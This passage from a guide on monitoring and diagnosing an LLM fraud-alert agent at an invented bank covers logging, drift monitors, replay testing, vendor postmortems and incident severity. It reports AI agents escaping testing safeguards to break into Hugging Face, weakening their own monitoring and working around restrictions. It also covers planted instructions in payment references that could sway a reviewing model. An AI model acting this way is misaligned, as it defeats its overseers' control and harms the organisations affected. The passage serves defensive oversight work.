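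Privacy is the bigger drawback, because the log becomes a second copy of whatever customer data the agent reads. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that data can leak from logs and telemetry as well as from the model, and that each needs its own protection. Restricting who may query the customer database doesn't keep the data private if forty developers can read it in the agent's logs. The survey recommends access controls, approval steps and a separation of duties to guard against insiders who abuse such access, so that no one person can both misuse the data and erase the evidence.

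The bank can reduce the risk by keeping two kinds of record. A short record of identifiers, version names, databases and row counts contains little personal data, so the bank can keep it for years. The bank can keep the full text in a restricted store for a shorter time, but that has to be longer than customers typically take to report fraud. Otherwise, the bank will delete the text of a wrong decision before anyone knows it was wrong. The bank should also keep a random sample of older runs in full, for comparison after an update.

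### The new query in the logs

The invented agent's visit to the customer database takes up two lines in the middle of an otherwise ordinary run.

| Time | Event | In the 3,000 baseline runs |
|---|---|---|
| 09:42:07 | The software sends the model the alert, instructions and procedures | Always |
| 09:42:09 | The agent searches the payments database and gets 41 transactions | Nearly always |
| 09:42:11 | The agent asks the customer database for everyone at the payee's address and gets 6 records | Never |
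| 09:42:12 | The software sends the 6 records to the model | Never |
| 09:42:15 | The agent closes the alert | Often |

The query stands out only when compared with the baseline, because nothing about it is an error. The database log contains a successful read by an authorised account, and IT operations sees a run that finished in eight seconds.

The entry at 09:42:12 may matter more to the security team than the query, because customer records left the bank at that moment. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that contracts list the data that must never reach a vendor's model, such as full account numbers, government identity numbers and biometric data. The bank would then log whether each request contained any of this data, so staff could tell within minutes whether the six records did, without relying on the vendor's assurances about what it keeps.

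### Security signals

A security rule for an agent can be much stricter than one for an employee, because the agent's job is narrower. An employee might have a good reason to open an unfamiliar database, but the payment-alert agent needs only the sources on a short list.

| Signal | Rule | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First access to a data store | The agent's account reads a database that is not on its approved list, or that it has not read in 90 days | IT has moved an approved database and given it a new name |
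| Unusual credential use | The account logs in from an unfamiliar machine or when no run is in progress | A backup server takes over, or an engineer runs a test |
| New outbound connection | The agent's server contacts an address outside a fixed list | The vendor moves its service to a new address |
| Changed log settings | Anyone changes what the agent's logs record, or where they go, without an approved change request | An engineer makes an urgent repair and files the paperwork afterwards |

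The approved list goes out of date unless staff maintain it, and they may stop if they see too many alarms about legitimate databases. The 90-day history needs no maintenance, but it treats whatever the agent did in the past as acceptable. If the agent was already reading the customer database when the bank started recording, the history rule would never raise an alarm about it. When access is new, the rule raises an alarm only once, because by the second day the access is already in the history. The alarm should therefore stay open until someone approves or blocks the access.

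Most of the false alarms have a matching entry in the bank's change log. Software can search the log before it alerts anybody and attach any matching entry to the alarm. It should not close the alarm automatically, because a change request to move a database does not authorise an agent to read new tables in it.

Any change to log settings should trigger an immediate alert to a person, whatever caused it. These changes are rare, so false alarms take up little time, and every other rule depends on the logs. The check should run on a system that the agent cannot reach, because the OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring.

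### Operational signals

Operational signals come from figures the business already collects. The thresholds below are starting points that a bank would adjust to its own normal variation.

| Signal | Rule | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | The share of alerts passed to investigators is outside the usual range for that weekday three days running | A holiday or a new scam changes the mix of payments |
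| Reversals | Staff reopen twice as many closed alerts in a month as usual | One fraud ring leads them to reopen many old cases |
| Queue length | Alerts wait more than four hours for a decision | An outage elsewhere releases a backlog |
| Cost per task | The average number of tokens or tool calls per alert rises by 20% | Customers start making more complicated payments |
| Staff overrides | Investigators reject the agent's recommendations half as often, or twice as often, as in the baseline | New investigators join, or the fraud policy changes |

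The rule on overrides covers falls as well as rises because a fall can also indicate a problem. Investigators may be rejecting fewer recommendations because the agent has improved, or because they have stopped checking its work.

These signals are better at detecting large faults than small ones. Suppose the invented agent should pass on about 500 of its 2,000 daily alerts, and the update raises its miss rate from 2% to 3.5%, as on the bank's test set. It would then miss 7 or 8 more alerts a day. But chance alone moves the number of referrals by about 19 from one day to the next, even if the mix of payments never changes. The bank would need more than seven weeks of data to detect the fall in referrals reliably, and by then customers would have reported some of the fraud.

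Rechecking is faster. If investigators each day reopen a random 100 of the roughly 1,500 alerts the agent closes, they will find about 20 misses in thirty days at the old miss rate and about 35 at the new one. That still takes a month, while a single run of the fixed test alerts produced similar evidence. But rechecking covers this month's payments, including kinds of fraud newer than the test alerts. The bank can speed it up by drawing more of the sample from risky groups, such as payments to newly opened accounts.

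### Complaints and staff reports

People notice effects that nobody has written a rule to detect. A customer may ask why a letter about her account mentions her brother, or an investigator may see a home address in a case summary that never used to contain one. A reasonable threshold for opening a case is one staff report of unexpected data access, or two customer complaints about the same effect within a week. Staff will sometimes report a feature that the bank approved without telling them, and complaints tend to rise after any outage or news story.

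Staff reports of errors are often too few to stand out in any one system. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals group these reports by capability, such as summarising, instead of by task. They imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Staff occasionally flag missing information in each, and only the combined reports show that the model omits information when its input is too long. The hospital can then fix all three by shortening the input.

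If three systems at a bank each average 4 complaints a week, a given system would get 7 or more by chance in about 11% of weeks. If all three get 7 in the same week, the total is 21 against an expected 12, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about 1% of weeks. Pooling the counts works when the systems share a cause, as they might after a vendor's update. If only one system is faulty, adding the others can hide the problem, so the bank should look at both the total and the separate counts.

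Complaint forms and internal reports should include the case number, which staff can match to a run identifier. Without it, an investigator who hears that the agent "did something odd last week" would have to search about 14,000 runs.

### Measuring drift from costs and decisions

Some financial systems base their decisions on a cost. A trading program buys less when trading is expensive, and a fraud model declines a payment when the expected loss is high enough. Aldridge and Krawciw propose monitoring such systems through the covariance between costs and decisions, which measures how strongly the two move together. If a program cuts its position by 0.2 units whenever the cost is one unit above average, and the cost has a variance of 1, the covariance is −0.2. If the program starts reacting more strongly to cost, the covariance moves further from zero, even if profits and average positions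 look normal.

The covariance also sets an upper limit on regret, which is the extra loss from acting on a forecast of the cost instead of the actual cost. Let *ĉ* be the forecast, *c* the actual cost, Δ the difference *c* − *ĉ*, and π(*c*) the decision that the system makes at cost *c*. For a single decision,

regret = −∫₀¹ Δ × [π(*ĉ* + *u*Δ) − π(*ĉ*)] d*u* ≤ −Δ × [π(*c*) − π(*ĉ*)].

As *u* goes from 0 to 1, the cost moves from its forecast to its actual value, and the integral adds up how far the decision shifts along the way. When the forecast is the average cost, the right-hand side averages to the negative of the covariance. If the decision changes linearly with the cost, the integral is the area of a triangle and the right-hand side is the area of the rectangle around it, so regret is exactly half of the upper limit, or 0.1 in the trading example.

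A bank can estimate the covariance from costs and decisions it has already recorded. To calculate the regret itself, it has to replay past decisions by rerunning the system at other costs while keeping every other input the same, which requires permission to send test requests. Neither task requires access to the model's weights.

Aldridge and Krawciw tested both versions on a simulated trading program over 500 periods. Before period 300, the program cut its position by 0.2 units for each unit of cost. From period 300 onwards it cut by 1.2 units but stayed within its position limit, so a check on the limit would not have detected the change. The monitor used the latest 20 periods and raised an alarm when its statistic was more than four standard deviations above normal. The replay version raised an alarm after 7 periods, and the version that used only recorded data raised one after 55.

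Replay was faster because it compares each decision with what the same system would have done at a different cost, so the effects of all other inputs cancel out. With recorded data alone, the statistic averaged 0.413 after the change, below the alarm level of 0.445, so the alarm went off only when random variation pushed the statistic up to that level. The general result was the same in simulations with other settings and random numbers, where replay detected every change and the method using recorded data alone took about three times as long on average.

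Their fraud example is closer to the invented bank's problem. A simulated model screens batches of 1,000 payments, and from batch 300 it wrongly treats membership of a certain customer group as a sign of fraud. The overall share of declined payments stays at 12.5%, and fraud losses barely change. But the share of legitimate payments that the model declines rises from 11% to 25% in that group and falls to 5% among everyone else. None of the alarms on the overall decline rate, fraud losses or total regret goes off in the 200 batches after the error begins, while an alarm on the ratio of regret to its upper limit goes off after 13. This ratio falls when a system's mistakes shift from close calls to confident errors.

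A bank that knew to track the affected group would have detected the problem faster with a simpler check, counting the group's declined payments. Each batch contains about 300 payments from the group, and the number declined would have jumped from about 37 to about 80, which is obvious in a single batch. The covariance monitor is useful when nobody has thought to track the group, but it can't be used until the bank learns which payments were fraudulent, usually weeks later. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest using a measure of the model's internal confidence in the meantime, but many vendors do not return the probabilities it requires.

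A higher alarm level reduces false alarms, but the monitor takes longer to detect changes and misses more of them. In repeated simulations of the fraud model, raising the level from three standard deviations to four increased the average delay from 18 batches to 35. At five standard deviations, the monitor missed 20% of changes. When the changes were two-thirds as strong, it missed 17% of them even at the lowest level.

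Because both examples are synthetic, they can show that the calculation works and detects the kind of change the designers put in, but not how often real systems drift this way or how many false alarms a bank would get from real costs and customers. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge that they simulated a single abrupt change and have not validated the monitor on production data. A slow drift could be harder to detect.

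The mathematics also assumes that the system uses a fixed formula to choose the decision with the lowest total cost. A language model that reads an alert and writes "close" does not clearly do this, and the bank has no cost input to vary in a replay. The invented bank could still track whether the agent remains more likely to pass an alert on when more money is at risk. If that tendency disappeared, it would be a reasonable warning sign, though without the formula's guarantee.

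### Letting another model read the logs

Rules catch only the problems somebody anticipated, and staff cannot read 2,000 runs a day, so banks can have another model read the logs and flag the runs that look wrong. Kellogg and colleagues recommend this arrangement for hospitals, where cheap automated screening would cover everything and people would review the flagged cases. They add that the screening model needs its own validation for each kind of problem it is supposed to find.

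Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 2 of the invented agent's 2,000 daily runs have an unintended effect on security, and the reviewing model flags 90% of such runs and 2% of the harmless ones. Staff get about 42 flagged runs a day, of which about 40 are harmless. At ten minutes each, checking them takes seven hours a day and finds about two problems. After a few weeks, people tend to skim, which is known as alert fatigue. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts had a far lower yield.

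There is less evidence about the cases that reviewing models miss. Kellogg and colleagues give no miss rates or measurements of fatigue, so a bank has to measure its own. Staff can start by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, but if they read 200 and find nothing wrong, as many as 1.5% of unflagged runs could still have problems, or about 29 missed runs a day.

Planting known cases works better. Staff could insert 50 records of invented bad runs among the real ones and count how many the reviewing model flags. If it flags 45, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. Staff can also use the planted records to test whether people still notice problems after three hundred harmless flags. This method measures detection only for the kinds of problem that somebody thought to plant, so the random sample is still needed.

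An attacker can also target the reviewing model. The logs contain text from outsiders, such as payment references, and a reference worded as an order to ignore the run might influence the reviewer as well as the agent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include monitoring logs among the things an attacker can poison. The bank should therefore let the reviewing model add alarms but not cancel those that fixed rules have raised. Ideally, the reviewer should also come from a different vendor than the agent's, since two copies of one model may well miss the same problem.

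Models may be more useful for preparing cases than for deciding them. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* reports that two presenters, Gupta and Mittal, found that AI made security analysts faster when it summarised, drafted and linked evidence, but created new incidents when teams asked an agent to make decisions or act on alerts. This is practitioners' experience rather than a controlled comparison, but the arithmetic also supports using models for preparation. If a model gathers the prompt, the tool calls and any matching change request in advance, a ten-minute review might take two minutes, and the seven hours would fall to less than an hour and a half.

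Grouping related alarms also helps. If the invented agent queries the customer database twelve times in a day, staff need one case with twelve examples rather than twelve alarms. The bank can set the thresholds for less urgent alarms according to how many cases its staff can read carefully. It will miss some problems that way, but staff would also miss problems if they had too many alarms to read properly.

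### What banks changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at other organisations. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, called the intrusion a warning to banks that deploy agents, while noting that it did not directly affect the financial industry. Reuters (2026) reported in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls* that several American banks then set up internal teams to examine their systems. The report relied on unnamed banking and industry sources, and its evidence is stronger for some of the changes it describes than for others.

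| What banks are changing | Reuters' sources | What it would do at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, separating them from critical systems, and improving detection | Four | The query to the customer database fails and leaves an error |
| Managing agents' accounts in the same programme as other identities | Two | Someone reviews the agent's permissions regularly |
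| Narrowing agents' credentials and permitted activities, and isolating test environments | Two | A mistake during a test cannot reach real customers |
| Limiting how long agents can work, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach | One | A run that normally takes eight seconds cannot continue for an hour |
| Preparing to operate without an agent | One | Investigators take over the alerts |

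Most of these are ordinary security measures that banks have long applied to employees and software. Banks are now adding them for agents, which suggests that some agents had more access than their jobs required. Reuters does not report how many banks have made each change or whether they have prevented anything.

The break-in is also an imperfect guide to what a bank's own agent might do, because the models involved were experimental and a payment-alert agent has a much narrower task. But the restrictions also help with ordinary faults, and they make monitoring easier. When an agent's account can read any database, staff have to decide whether each new access is suspicious. If the account can read only three, any attempt to reach a fourth produces a refusal, which is a much clearer signal.

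A system that is refused an action and then succeeds by another route is an even clearer warning sign. Anthropic's October cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions, are a good reason to treat this as urgent. The most common false alarm occurs when a password expires and the software tries again with a new one. A limit on running time makes an endless loop fail visibly, but it also interrupts some legitimate long tasks.

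One of Reuters' sources said the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. But staying on an older model has its own risks, and tighter permissions protect the bank whichever version it runs.

Operating without the agent may be the hardest of these changes to get right. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American bankers, covered in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, 34% chose shutdown protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared. They were picking their weakest area, so their banks may still have a way to switch a model off. Even if the invented bank could switch its agent off, it would then have to send investigators 2,000 alerts a day instead of about 500. Kellogg and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it goes offline, and recommend that they regularly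 practise important tasks without it. The fraud team could screen one day's alerts by hand every month, which would also give the bank fresh human decisions to compare with the agent's.

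## Finding the cause and judging the severity

Once the bank has ruled out ordinary variation, it has to find out what caused the change and how serious the effects are. It often has to judge the severity first, because harm can continue while staff look for the cause.

### Four possible causes

The cause can be the bank's own configuration or data, the vendor or an intermediary, an attacker, or something in the outside world. The invented bank's missed alerts could come from an edited procedure document, a new model, payment references worded as instructions, or a new kind of scam.

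| Possible cause | What staff would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | An entry in the change log, and normal behaviour when staff restore the old setting | The behaviour continues with all the bank's old settings restored |
| The vendor or intermediary | Different answers to fixed requests sent straight to the model | The old model version behaves the same way under the same conditions |
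| An attacker | Orders hidden in text from outsiders, or unfamiliar logins | The behaviour also appears on clean test alerts |
| The outside world | Worse results on live alerts but not on fixed test alerts | The agent now decides the same old alerts differently |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds that a model can cause harm while working exactly as designed, so investigators should not assume an attack. It describes a hypothetical financial advisory firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its files does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured. Only the vendor can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs can show a harmful pattern but not its source.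 Nobody has yet tested the paper's method across real investigations, but the example matches how access is divided between a bank and its vendor.

### Preserving the evidence

Some evidence disappears within seconds, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first. For a bank, this is the full text the model received, which is lost when the request ends unless software logs it. The memory of the running agent software comes next, followed by the logs and the retrieved documents, which colleagues may edit at any time. The model's weights and training data last longest and may explain the most, but the vendor holds them.

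Before anyone restarts the agent or corrects a procedure, staff should suspend automatic log deletion and copy the current documents, settings and permissions. For each copy, they should record who made it, when they made it, and its hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).

Investigators need the links between records as much as the records themselves. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave two language models the logs of agents working in a simulated bank. The agents had cited their sources by labels such as "in-3", and the models had to work out which record each label meant. In 28 cases, doing so required a table that the researchers had withheld. Claude Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of its answers were right. A bank that gave even the 22 correct answers to a court or a vendor would be presenting guesses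 as findings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends that a person check the cited records rather than a model's summary of them.

### Recent changes and the trouble with coincidence

Once staff have secured the evidence, they list everything that changed shortly before the system's behaviour did, using the bank's change log and notices from the vendor and any intermediary. Each change is a possible cause, but its timing alone does not prove that it caused the fault.

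Patterns in the logs can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through responses from online services. But service responses carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that they are a weak point. Likewise, if 85% of the invented agent's bad runs used a certain procedure document, staff would need to know what share of its good runs also used it.

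Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that nobody should attribute an agent's behaviour to something in its history without rerunning the agent with only that changed. This standard is demanding for a busy bank, but it is the right one for any claim the bank intends to make to its vendor.

### Replaying the run

A replay runs a recorded case again. Khatchadourian points out that a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools, mixes changes in the agent with changes in the data. A controlled replay gives the agent the tool results recorded at the time, so if the current agent still behaves differently, changes in the data cannot be the reason. But the agent may ask a question that has no recorded answer, such as who else lives at the payee's address, so staff also need a copy of the customer database from the day of the original case. If the agent can close alerts or change records, staff have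 to reset the test copy before each replay.

One successful replay is weak evidence that a correction fixed the failure. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored failed runs in the simulated back office of an online retailer, replaced one of the agent's actions and let the same agent continue. As a placebo, they also restarted each run with the original action. When they restarted runs at random points and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. At that rate, an engineer who made a useless edit to the prompt and reran three failed cases would have a 62% chance of seeing at least one succeed. The bank therefore needs repeated runs both with and without the correction.

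Canale and Soulis also asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failures by proposing one replacement action for each. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51 points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair. Models are therefore useful for suggesting possible causes, which staff can then test. Even a correction that works may not reveal why the agent made the original mistake.

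Replays can also agree with one another but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

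That experiment did not involve an AI model, and a hosted model adds variation that a bank cannot save. An exact replay of the invented agent is probably impossible, so staff have to run each case many times and compare how often each result occurs. If the vendor has replaced the model since the incident, the replay tests the new model instead.

### Changing one layer at a time

To find the layer responsible, staff restore the bank's old instructions, documents and tool settings one at a time in a test copy and check whether the behaviour stops. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025 after users complained that Codex, its coding agent, had got worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team describe removing more than 60 optional settings to reduce the number of variables, then running the same tests on each type of hardware and each recent version of the software.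 They ruled out web search and two months of prompt changes as causes. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that a bug had made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but they found no single large cause. A bank may also have to accept that several small changes are responsible.

The bank can compare the vendor's layers even though it cannot restore them. If the old model version is still available under a pinned name, staff can run both versions with everything else the same. If two cloud platforms offer the same version and the problem appears on only one of them, the fault probably lies in that platform's serving software or hardware.

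Comparing providers works only if both run the same model. Khatchadourian and Franco's experiment, which they describe as validation across providers, compares Qwen on a local computer with Granite on IBM's cloud. If one had been inconsistent, the experiment could not have shown whether the model or the provider was responsible.

An intermediary can sometimes identify where a fault originated. In February 2026 GitHub, which offers other companies' models in its Copilot coding assistant, had trouble keeping one of them available. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot GPT-5.1-Codex* (2026) attributes the problem to the upstream model provider. Customers who could reach the model only through GitHub could not have established this themselves.

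### Looking for planted instructions

Staff should search everything the model received in the affected runs, including payment references, emails and tool results, for text addressed to an AI system. The text may be in another language or use unusual characters to get past a filter. If staff find such text, they can remove it and replay the run repeatedly. If the behaviour stops, the text contributed to it, though staff still have to find out who wrote it and why. If the behaviour continues at the same rate, the text was probably harmless. Finding nothing rules out planted text only if the logs contain everything the model read.

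### The invented bank's probable cause

Suppose the invented bank's change log contains one relevant entry. Shortly before the trouble began, an employee added a line to a procedure document advising investigators to consider whether other people at the payee's address have reported fraud. The vendor has announced nothing, but it still offers the approved model version under a pinned name. Staff run the 1,000 test alerts through all four combinations of model and document, with these invented results:

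| | Old procedure | Edited procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved model version** | 20 missed alerts, no customer database queries | 21 missed alerts, no queries |
| **Current model** | 34 missed alerts, no queries | 35 missed alerts, 12 queries |

The current model misses 14 more alerts than the approved version, whether it uses the original or the edited procedure. Two runs of an unchanged system typically differ by about 4, so a change on the vendor's side very probably caused the additional misses. Editing the procedure had no detectable effect on the number of misses.

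The database queries appear only when the current model reads the edited procedure. Restoring either the old document or the old model would have stopped them, so staff would have blamed their colleague if they had restored only the document, or the vendor if they had restored only the model. Changing one layer at a time is misleading when a fault depends on two changes, so staff should test the combinations whenever two changes happened close together.

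The agent also needed permission to run the queries. Access records show that its account could read the customer database from the start, because an administrator had copied its permissions from an investigator's account. An attack is unlikely, since the agent runs the queries even on clean test alerts and staff find no planted instructions in the live runs. A new scam cannot explain worse results on old alerts, although it could be adding to the losses on live ones.

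The comparison of model versions shows that something changed on the vendor's or an intermediary's side, but not whether it was the model's weights or the software around them. Staff ran each combination only once and should repeat all four. The agent should have passed on every test alert, so the results don't show how it handles harmless payments.

### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Vendors can also take weeks to find a fault in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that served its Claude models in August and September 2025.

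| Fault | What went wrong | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting occasionally favoured absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token | 25–26 August | Rolled back on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

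The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

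Customers on other platforms saw little of this. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect either platform. Two banks using the same model on different platforms could therefore have sent Anthropic accurate but conflicting reports.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and then fail, and the result depended on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code for that model as a precaution.

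The company's evaluations did not show the decline that users were describing. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the mistake might not change the final score. Engineers knew that complaints were increasing but could not connect them to a particular change. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's routine change.

Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers may read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. This protection is valuable to a bank, whose prompts contain customer data, but the vendor may be unable to examine a failure unless the bank sends an example.

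Users' reports started the investigation. In early August they were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, but by the end of the month they were too frequent and persistent to dismiss. Specific examples and patterns across different uses then helped engineers separate the three faults. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, announced that the company had identified the causes.

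### Can a bank rely on the vendor's monitoring?

There is a reasonable case for relying on the vendor, which knows the model best, employs the specialists and sees far more traffic than any one customer. A small bank that duplicated the vendor's work would spend a lot and probably do it worse. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems.

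Six months later, Anthropic had a similar problem in a different part of its business. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in March and April 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It then introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Finally, it told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words, an instruction that had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test.

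Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its own staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. The company said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

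The changes did not affect customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API. A bank's coding assistant could therefore have become worse while its payment-alert agent, which called the same model through the API, worked normally.

In both of Anthropic's cases and in OpenAI's Codex investigation, customers complained before the vendor's own tests found anything. Three cases can't show how often vendors' monitoring fails, because vendors rarely publish postmortems of faults they catch before release. But they do show that a vendor can miss a fault for weeks while customers are noticing it, so a bank can't leave all the monitoring to its vendor.

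The bank's own tests have limits too. Suppose the invented agent had used Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, when 16% of its requests were misrouted, and that misrouting doubled the miss rate on those requests from 2% to 4%. The 1,000 test alerts would have produced about 23 misses instead of 20, a difference well within ordinary variation. No customer could have found the compiler bug, so a bank depends on the vendor to diagnose and repair the model.

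### Judging the severity

Severity depends on five things:

- **Harm done:** the money lost, data exposed and wrong decisions made so far.
- **Harm still possible:** what the system could do with its present permissions before somebody stops it.
- **Reversibility:** whether the bank can undo the effects. It can reopen a closed alert, but it can't call back customer records that have reached another company.
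- **Spread:** how many customers and systems are affected, including other deployments that use the same model.
- **Confidence in the cause:** how sure staff are of the explanation. If they don't know the cause, they can't say when the problem will recur or what else it might affect.

The scale below is an example, and a bank would set its own limits for the amount of money and number of customers involved. The scale is separate from the legal thresholds for reporting an incident.

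| Level | Criteria | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | No harm to customers or security, easy to undo, confined to one task | Case summaries become longer and take investigators an extra minute to read |
| 2. Moderate | Limited harm that the bank can undo, with little prospect of worse | The agent refuses to explain scam emails, and half a day's work builds up |
| 3. Serious | Some customers may have lost money, or data has gone where it should not, and more harm is possible | The agent closes more fraud alerts and sends unapproved customer records to the vendor |
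| 4. Critical | Severe or irreversible harm is continuing or spreading | An attacker uses planted text to make an agent send out customer records in bulk |

The bank should use the highest severity level supported by credible evidence, and move up a level if the cause is unknown and the harm may be continuing. This will overstate the severity of some incidents, so somebody should review the level within a day. Otherwise level 3 will become routine and staff will stop treating it as urgent.

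The invented bank's incident starts at level 3 because the agent is missing 7 or 8 more alerts a day than before and customer records have already left the bank. Once staff have blocked the database and arranged extra checks on closed alerts, less further harm is possible. They might then lower the incident to level 2 if they find that no customer lost money and the vendor kept none of the records.

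### Acting before the cause is clear

The bank should act before it knows the cause if serious harm is continuing, if it could not undo further harm, or if the precaution has very little downside. Copying the evidence first is worth a delay of a few minutes, but not while money or customer data is leaving the bank.

Restricting the system is usually the best first step. The agent in the hypothetical example worked for months without the customer database, so blocking its access causes almost no disruption and stops the leak whatever the cause. Staff can also let the agent recommend decisions without carrying them out, which protects customers while staff continue to collect evidence.

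Rolling back makes sense when a recent change is the main suspected cause and the old version is available. An AI system may have several things to roll back. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list prompts, safety policies, retrieval filters, stored memories, model versions, tool permissions and data sources, and recommend written instructions for handling each type of incident. Reversing everything at once may be right in an emergency, but staff will then need the test copy to find out which change caused the problem.

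Stopping the agent completely is right at level 4, or when the bank can't restrict it reliably. At lower levels, the cost may exceed the benefit. Without the agent, the invented bank's investigators would have to screen about 1,500 more alerts a day. At ten minutes each, that is 250 hours, or £10,000 a day at £40 an hour. The agent currently misses 17 or 18 alerts a day. If one in ten of those is a real fraud costing £3,000, even investigators who missed nothing would prevent only about £5,000 of losses a day. Stopping the agent would break even if each fraud cost roughly £5,700. In practice, tired investigators with four times their usual workload would also miss some fraud, and customers would wait longer for legitimate payments.

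A narrower restriction may achieve most of the benefit. Suppose 18 of the 25 newly missed test alerts involve newly opened accounts, and the agent closes 150 such alerts a day. Rechecking all 150 would take investigators 25 hours of work and cost about £1,000. This calculation includes only money, and a bank might reasonably pay more to protect customers who could not afford the loss.

A vendor can also make the decision for the bank. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and the service companies use to call OpenAI's models. Engineers rolled the update back after about 50 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process reapply it, causing a second disruption of 34 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). A bank that had switched its agent back on after the first recovery would have lost it again an hour and a half later. After any rollback, whether by the vendor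 or the bank itself, the bank should make sure that nothing can reapply the change automatically, rerun its tests and keep the fallback ready until the results have stayed normal for a while.

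## Reporting to the vendor

The invented bank has good evidence that something changed at the vendor or an intermediary. It can't find out what changed or fix it, so it has to report the problem to a company that knows almost nothing about how the bank screens payments.

### What each side knows

The vendor can inspect the model's weights, the software that serves the model and the route each request took through its servers. It can check whether other customers' results changed on the same day, and correct or withdraw a faulty version. It can also search far more records than any customer has. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

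Even large searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained an intrusion from January.

The bank knows what the agent was supposed to do and what happened as a result, but to an engineer at the vendor, a closed alert looks the same whether the payment was honest or fraudulent. OpenAI had a similar difficulty after its agents used an exposed access key to retrieve data from a health agency in the Australian state of Victoria. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI could list what the agents had retrieved, but could not tell how much of that data should have been accessible, because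 that depended on the agency's policies.

### Where to send a report

A bank usually reports a fault through a support ticket or, if it is a large customer, through its account team. If it buys the model through an intermediary, it sends the ticket to the intermediary. Cloud companies typically promise a faster first reply to customers who pay for a higher support plan and report a more serious disruption, but they normally don't promise how soon they will fix the fault. Severity categories also tend to be based on how badly a service is impaired, so a model that answers promptly but wrongly may be given a low severity.

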